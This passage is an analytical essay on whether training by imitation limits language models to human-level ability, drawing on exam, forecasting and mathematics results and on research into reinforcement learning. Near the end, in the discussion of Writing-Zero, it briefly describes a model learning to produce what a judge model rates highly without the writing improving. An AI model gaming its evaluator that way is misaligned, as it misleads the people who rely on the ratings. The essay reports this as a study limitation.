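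Even his lowest overall estimate contradicts the average-writer ceiling, because the typical author in GPT-4's training text is not a lawyer and would surely fail the bar exam. A defender of the ceiling could make the narrower claim that, on a legal question, the model does no better than the typical author of legal text. This is a reasonable reading of the mixture formula, since a legal question makes it likely that a lawyer is writing. The bar exam doesn't refute the narrower claim, because GPT-4 did about as well overall as the typical person who passed.

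The narrower claim is hard to test with OpenAI's other percentiles because they compare GPT-4 with students and applicants rather than with the people who write about each subject. But those percentiles range from below the 5th to the 99th, a wider spread than we would expect if any simple rule tied a model to the average.

A model might outperform the average writer in its training data by following the majority, as the chess models did at low temperature. If GPT-4 did this, a lower temperature should have raised its bar exam score, but Martínez found temperature made no significant difference on the multiple-choice questions. This is weak evidence against the majority explanation, because post-training can have much the same effect as lowering the temperature.

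### Breadth across subjects

A model that is merely good at everything can beat the best writer on a test that covers enough subjects. The 28 exams on which GPT-4 averaged 74% cover too few specialist subjects to be an example of this. Most are on school subjects or general aptitude, and only four call for specialist knowledge, one in medicine and three in wine. A brilliant student who scored 90% on the other 24 and got 25% on those four by guessing would average about 81%, which is higher than GPT-4's average.

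MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, is a better test of breadth. The base model scored 86.4% with five worked examples in each prompt. If all subjects count equally, a person who answered every question correctly in ten of them would still need about 84% on the other 47 to match GPT-4. Probably nobody could do that, although OpenAI didn't report any one person's score across all 57 subjects.

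The best-writer ceiling probably fails on very broad tests, because a model can draw on more subjects than any one writer knows. For example, a model can outscore both a lawyer and a chemist on a test that covers law and chemistry. GPT-4's results on such tests don't show that it knew more than the specialists in any single subject.

### Programming and mathematics contests

GPT-4 did far worse in contests that require working out something new. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, was 392, below the 5th percentile. On LeetCode, which has practice problems, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. On the AMC 10, an American mathematics contest for students up to tenth grade, it got 5 of the 25 questions right, which is what guessing would achieve on average, since each question has five options. The contest gives partial credit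 for blanks, so leaving every question blank would have scored 37.5 points, more than GPT-4's 30.

These numbers are less precise than they look. GPT-4 got 10 of 25 questions right on the AMC 12, which is for older students and generally harder, but a difference of five questions could easily be chance. The Codeforces rating of 392 is an average over simulations of ten contests, with ten attempts at each problem. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulations, and each of those counted as a rating of zero. The rest therefore average about 780, which is still poor. GPT-4's best rating in a single contest was around 1300.

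One explanation is that GPT-4 did well wherever it had plenty of text to learn from. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a critique of language models, takes this view, contrasting GPT-4's near-top results on tests such as the SAT with its much weaker results on China's civil service and university entrance exams. There is less training text for the Chinese exams, and they require more reasoning.

A hard exam can also make a weak performance look strong. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on that year's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The exam was too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 earned 49 of the 229 points for questions without images, or about a fifth. Scaled to the full 360 points, this is 77, which would have put it between the 80th and 90th percentiles of applicants. It also had the advantage of skipping multiple-choice questions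 when it was unsure.

None of the four limits explains GPT-4's poor contest results, so those results don't support a ceiling. Even the lowest limit allows a model to match the typical author, and GPT-4 was well below the typical Codeforces contestant. It may have done badly because people publish finished solutions more often than the false starts that led to them, so a model sees few examples of how to search for a solution. Later models, which developers trained with reinforcement learning on checked results, do much better.

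### Forecasting

Forecasting questions leave room for a model to do better than anyone because, unlike exam questions, they have no examiner who already knows the answers. Researchers usually grade forecasts by the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

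GPT-4 was a poor forecaster at first. Schoenegger and Park entered it in a three-month tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus (*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, 2023). Its forecasts were not significantly better than always answering 50%, and were significantly worse than the human crowd's median forecast.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested 14 models on 914 questions from five forecasting sites, published after the models' training data ended. Most of the models did about as well as chance. The best version of GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.208, against 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). The researchers then built a system that searched for news articles, summarized them, asked GPT-4 for several forecasts and combined the answers. This lowered the score to 0.186, and training GPT-4 further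 on forecasts that had beaten the crowd lowered it to 0.179.

The system did beat the crowd, by 0.240 to 0.247, on a selected 22% of forecasts. In these, the crowd was unsure, the question was fairly new and the system had at least five relevant articles. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with the crowd weighted four times as heavily, improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146. So the system may have added something the crowd had missed, but this isn't evidence that it went beyond what all writers know. Another forecaster with independent errors would also improve an average, and the missing information may have been in an article that the crowd hadn't read.

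*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the median forecast of twelve models on 31 questions with the median of a crowd drawn from 925 people. The models scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, where lower is better. The abstract describes this as rivaling human crowds, but the paper counted the two as equal if they were within 0.081 of each other, a margin larger than the difference between the human crowd and somebody who always answers 50%. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, which was better than the human crowd, but not significantly. The same model had done no better than always answering 50% in the earlier tournament, which suggests that these results depend heavily on which few dozen questions are used.

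These comparisons are also hard to relate to the best-writer ceiling. Halawi and colleagues cite an analysis by Metaculus in which the combined forecast of all its users consistently beat that of the best 5, 10 or 30. A model that loses to a crowd may therefore still be better than the best individual. *ForecastBench* (2024) also uses medians, but separate ones for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. On 200 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

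AI systems have improved a lot since 2024, when the scores of 0.121 and 0.122 could have suggested that a model was stuck at the level of the public. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same benchmark, though it did worse than market prices on a harder set of questions. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still considered its professional forecasters better than AI and projected that they would lose their lead by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

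Some of these claims are disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with superforecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The newsletter Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, considers AI close to the best humans but calls tournament results "more like exhibition results". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, but not yet on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

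The systems of 2026 search the news, combine several models and rely on much more post-training, so their success is weak evidence about imitation alone. A market price combines what many traders know, so it can serve as a benchmark for pooled knowledge. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) checked 527 human and AI entries on the leaderboard in August and found that none had significantly beaten the price, after correcting for the number of tests. This strict standard could hide small improvements. According to Hindustan Times, FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the cup, has made 6% since June by betting on its AI's forecasts when they differ from market prices, but a few months of profit could be luck.

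### The apparent plateau

In November 2024, Andreessen said on his podcast with Horowitz that about six models were hitting the same ceiling. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its modest reception seemed to confirm that training larger models on more text had stopped bringing worthwhile gains. If six companies separately built models that got stuck near human level, an obvious explanation is that the models were all imitating humans.

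Andreessen and Horowitz instead blamed a limited supply of data. In Berger (2024), *'We're running out of human knowledge' to train AI*, Andreessen says that developers have trained the big models on nearly everything people have put on the internet. He adds that AI companies were hiring thousands of programmers, doctors and lawyers to write answers by hand. Like Silver and Sutton's point about the supply of data, this explanation doesn't put the limit at human level. The article also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers would run out of public text between 2026 and 2032.

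The companies' results were not independent either. They trained similar networks on much the same web pages, with similar amounts of computation. OpenAI describes how a model's loss depends on computation by

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are constants, with b negative. It fitted this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. Suppose that ten times as much computation reduces the removable part of the loss by 10%. Then twice as much reduces it by only 3%. Six companies whose budgets differ by a factor of two would end up with very similar models, whether or not there was a ceiling nearby. The next model would also need ten times the computation for another 10%, so each step would look expensive for what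 it achieved.

Many tests also show progress poorly once scores approach 100%. GPT-3.5 answered 30% of MMLU questions incorrectly and GPT-4 13.6%, a gain of 16.4 points. If each later model reduced errors by the same factor, the next would get 6.2% wrong and gain 7.4 points, and the one after that would gain only 3.4, so steady progress would look like a plateau. Errors in the answer key make this worse. If the key were wrong on 6% of questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 94%, and one that had learned the examiners' mistakes could score higher.

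Finally, scores near a human level don't always stay there, as ForecastBench shows. There are also so many human levels, from the typical student to the best specialist, that almost any score is close to one of them.

We can estimate how much a plateau should change anyone's mind. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is an even chance that imitation has a ceiling near human level. If it has one, the probability of seeing a plateau by early 2025 might be 0.8. If it doesn't, shortages of text, similar budgets and crowded tests could still make a plateau likely, with a probability of perhaps 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the odds go from 1 to

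0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14

The probability of a ceiling therefore rises from 50% to 53%, about a fifth of a bit of evidence. This result depends almost entirely on how likely a plateau would have been without a ceiling. The skeptic could argue that this likelihood was only 0.1, which would raise the probability of a ceiling to 89%, or odds of 8 to 1. But the other explanations for a plateau make 0.1 much too low.

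### The results against the four limits

The table also includes two experiments from the same period. BrainBench tested how well models predict neuroscience results, and in the other experiment GPT-3.5 worked out the names of cities from distances. A result far below a limit counts as not bearing on it, because a weak model would fall short whether or not the limit existed.

| Result | Average-writer | Best-writer | Pooled-knowledge | Text-inference |
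|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's best exam results | Contradicts | Does not bear | Does not bear | Does not bear |
| Base GPT-4 on 57 subjects | Contradicts | Probably contradicts, but only for broad tests | Does not bear | Does not bear |
| GPT-4 in programming and mathematics contests | Does not bear | Does not bear | Does not bear | Does not bear |
| Forecasting in 2023 and 2024 | Does not bear | Supports slightly | Supports slightly | Does not bear |
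| BrainBench | Contradicts | Probably contradicts | Does not bear | Does not bear |
| Cities identified from distances | Does not bear | Does not bear | Contradicts | Does not bear |
| The apparent plateau | Does not bear | Supports slightly | Supports slightly | Does not bear |

Forecasting has two "slightly" entries because the models came close to groups of people without clearly passing them. Either a ceiling or a technology that was still improving could explain this result.

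Most of this record is consistent with the best-writer ceiling within a single subject. GPT-4 ranked near the top among high-school biology students, but OpenAI didn't compare it with professional biologists. Its legal essays were probably worse than most lawyers', and its programs were much worse than a good programmer's. BrainBench is the main exception, although it compared the models with the average of a group of experts, not the best of them.

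The last column is empty because most of these tests cover things that people already know, so they can't measure how much more a model could have learned from the same text. Forecasting comes closest to measuring this. Halawi and colleagues' system could read the news but still did worse than people following much the same news. The articles therefore probably contained more evidence than the system used, so the limit on those questions was its ability to draw conclusions from text.

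## What models trained on checked results show about imitation

Models trained on checked results have made their most impressive discoveries in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of Paul Erdős's famous unit-distance conjecture, found by one of its unreleased models. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. OpenAI says each advance solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, as saying that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

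Unlike such announcements, the fixed test described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how often a model fails. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. A model has up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, though not reliably. For example, it solved problem 548 in one of three attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

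Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by people as well as by AI, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Many of the solutions came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it considered significant into 372 families. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some famous problems with claimed solutions in the manuscripts, including the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

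Mathematicians have not yet checked most of this. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

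OpenAI says that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. That would be a big change from September, when it claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the earlier effort took a large swarm of agents and perhaps millions of dollars. OpenAI has not published its prompts, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Engadget that he would treat the one-agent claim as unverified until other people can use the model. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, which doesn't affect whether a proof accepted by Lean is correct.

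A proof can be correct without being original. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. That is a fair complaint about credit, but work built entirely from published findings can still be new, as Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis was.

The solutions in Epoch AI's own test are the best evidence against a pooled-knowledge ceiling on language models. A program checked them, outsiders ran the test, and nobody knew a proof for any of the 68 problems when it began. But the solutions don't refute such a ceiling on imitation, because Astra was also trained by reinforcement learning on checked results. We can't tell from the proofs whether imitation taught Astra nearly everything it needed, or whether imitation taught it to write like a mathematician and the later training taught it to find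 proofs.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers have tried to separate the two contributions by comparing a base model with the same model after the further training. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 50% of its attempts and a hard one in 2%. After training, it solves the easy one in 95% of its attempts and never solves the hard one. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 26% and the trained model 47.5%. With a hundred attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the easy one and has an 87% chance of solving the hard one, so it averages about 93%. The trained model is more reliable on a single attempt, but it can't exceed 50% with any number of attempts because it can no longer solve the hard problem.

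To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw n attempts, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is 53%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), using models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage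 of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's first-attempt success rate on new problems, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved about 43 fewer of them than the base model. Another pair of models showed the same pattern on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. The base model solved 23 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

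Some of these successes must be lucky guesses, but guessing doesn't explain the result. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest remaining ones. Leaving out one unclear case, they found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The starting models also caught up in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

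The evidence that training narrows a model's range is less consistent. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on MATH500, an easier set of problems, and all six trained models beat the base model by 0.2 to 1.2 points at 256 attempts. So the evidence that the base model catches up with trained models over many attempts is stronger than the evidence that it overtakes them.

They also found that training a model to imitate worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, did widen its range. The trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts. In this comparison, imitation added abilities, unlike reinforcement learning. But because the model was imitating a machine, the result doesn't show how much it could have learned from people.

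### Why training might add nothing, and how it still could

The usual training method gives a reason to expect this pattern. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and the method calculates

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

over the group. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, its A is about 2.65 and that of each of the others is about −0.38. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one group of eight in a thousand will contain a success.

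But a model may be able to learn the steps of a solution it never completes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simpler tasks lets a model build long chains of reasoning that its base model lacked. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It can do every step, but it will complete the proof only about once in a million attempts, too rarely for anyone to have seen it. If training on short problems raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time.

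Ordering problems from easy to hard would supply the early successes that this training requires. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model. Mingjie Liu and colleagues similarly claim in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries".

The model's range in the table above shrank as training went on, but this may not count against *ProRL*, because the model had apparently begun to memorize its 2,000 training problems. Between steps 300 and 450, its first-attempt score rose by nearly nine points on those problems and by only about one on others. Long training on a much larger variety of problems might have a different effect, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could eventually take a model past its base model.

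### Getting similar results without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely answers likelier, it should be possible to do the same thing directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing answers from a sharpened version of the model's own distribution:

q(y) ∝ p(y)^α

Here p(y) is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer y, and q(y) is the probability after sharpening. They set α to 4. Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin with algebra or geometry. Algebra has one continuation, with an overall probability of 0.4, and geometry has three, with 0.2 each. If α is 2, sharpening whole answers gives algebra a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and geometry 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the solution will more often start with algebra. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares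 the probabilities of the first step, which are 0.4 for algebra and 0.6 for geometry. The weights are then 0.16 and 0.36, so the model usually produces a geometric answer, although each of those was originally half as probable as the algebraic one.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps one of the two versions, favoring the one the model gives a higher probability, and repeats. This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once. The program uses no information about whether an answer is correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one of their three models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

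| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

In mathematics, lowering the temperature alone gives two-thirds of the improvement from training, and sharpening gives 87%. So most of the ability was already in the base model's weights, although an ordinary sample was right only half the time. The programming results are weaker evidence because training covered only mathematics. Another of the three models, Phi-3.5-mini, hardly improved at mathematics with training (from 40.0% to 40.6%), so sharpening needed only a small gain to beat the trained version.

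*Power-SMC* (2026) reports about the same accuracy as the original method at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the original's slowness to choosing points at random, when the answers that matter differ mainly at a few points where the model is unsure what to write next.

However, the original method works less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on newer models. On MATH500, it gave Qwen3-4B less than a fifth of the improvement that reinforcement learning gave. On AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. This could be because the base model's most probable answers to hard problems are wrong, or because the program can't find them when they are thousands of tokens long.

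### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues then looked for the source of the improvement. They gave the base model and its trained version the same unfinished answer and compared each model's most likely next token. If the two tokens matched, the base model wrote the next token; otherwise, they used the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but on 120 AIME problems this combination was right 18.4% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one, which means it recovered about 90% of the improvement.

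The first of these tokens was always "Alright". Making the base model begin with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a third of the improvement. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at preset kinds of places cut its score to 4.5%, so the word seems to help only where there is something to check.

If the model has mostly seen "Alright" before long, careful solutions, the word probably works as a clue to who is writing. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this cue to the training data. People don't often begin a solution with "Alright, I have this problem", so the text containing this phrase may well be the output of other models. If so, some of what this base model learned by imitation came from models already trained on checked results, and its hidden abilities are weaker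 evidence about what human text can teach.

With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, so the base model caught up here too. The combination solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. If the result holds up, the trained model's score at 256 attempts understates how useful its choices are, because the model loses variety along with its errors. The researchers caution that the combination's score doesn't show that training created reasoning the base model couldn't have produced.

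### What each answer would imply for the four limits

Suppose first that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already produce. Then imitation taught the model much more than its ordinary answers showed. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 would count as evidence against a ceiling on imitation, because a base model with enough attempts and a proof checker could have made them too. GPT-4's poor results in programming contests would partly reflect how people got answers from it.

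If training on checked results adds abilities, the best-writer or pooled-knowledge ceiling could be a real limit on imitation in mathematics, and developers have found a way around it. A skeptic whose claim was only about imitation would then have been right, but we could conclude little from that claim about the models people now use.

The two possibilities are closer than they sound, because "could produce" depends on how many attempts we allow. A model that samples at temperature 1 gives every possible text some probability, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if there is one, so what matters is how much it would cost to get the proof. Astra's proofs of problem 126 cost $154 to $249 each. At $200 per attempt, a base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would need about $200,000 for a proof, which a company might pay. If it succeeds once in a million, the proof would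 cost about $200 million. Raising the success rate from one in a million to one in three is elicitation in principle, but people who want the proof will regard it as a new ability.

The evidence favors elicitation for problems that a base model solves within a few hundred attempts. This evidence comes from small models and problems with known answers, so nobody can infer from it how many attempts the base model behind Astra would need to settle a mathematical question that had been open for decades.

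### Fields where nobody can check the answer

If this training depends on checking answers, we might expect models to improve only where answers can be checked. Andreessen contrasted mathematics with philosophy on this point in early 2025. *SARL* (2026) calls the problem a "bottleneck of verifiability", since the method relies on tasks with an objectively correct answer and a program that can recognize it.

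One reply is that an ability learned in mathematics may carry over to other subjects. Karan and Du's results offer a little support for this. They also had a language model score their models' responses to general requests, such as for movie reviews and help with emails. Training on mathematics raised the scores of all three models, but only slightly, for example from 7.05 to 7.62 for Qwen2.5-7B. Sharpened sampling raised that model's score to 8.59 with no training. Training on mathematics doesn't even reliably help with other subjects that have checkable answers. It cut Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21% to 13%.

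*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested how well training transfers between open-ended requests and tasks with checkable answers in small models, and found that the transfer was asymmetric. Training on chat requests, with another model's ratings as the reward, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with checked answers did. Gains on open-ended requests depended more on what the model was trained on and what was rewarded. The first result is also further evidence for elicitation, because a model that gets better at mathematics through training on conversation probably had the mathematical ability already.

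Developers can also train a model to substitute for the missing checker. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains one model to compare two pieces of creative writing and criticize them using principles it sets out itself, then uses that model's judgments to train a second model to write. As with human ratings, this can improve the writing only as long as the judge can tell which piece is better. Beyond that point, the second model learns to produce what the judge rates highly, even if the writing is no better.

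Models do get better at open-ended tasks, so the prediction that improvement stops there is too strong. The evidence so far fits a weaker prediction, that models improve more slowly and less reliably on these tasks than on ones with checkable answers. That prediction is hard to test because, without a checker, progress is hard to measure as well as to train for. If a model wrote better philosophy than any person, graders might not notice, and if they preferred its essays, it might only have become more persuasive.

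Subjects also don't divide neatly into those a program can check and those it can't. A program can sometimes check the logic of a philosopher's argument, but it can't check whether the premises are true. In mathematics, checking often takes a lot of work. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture is 18 pages long, and its Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI, mainly because it relies on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new or worth proving. Bloom made that judgment for the Erdős problems when he chose the 68.
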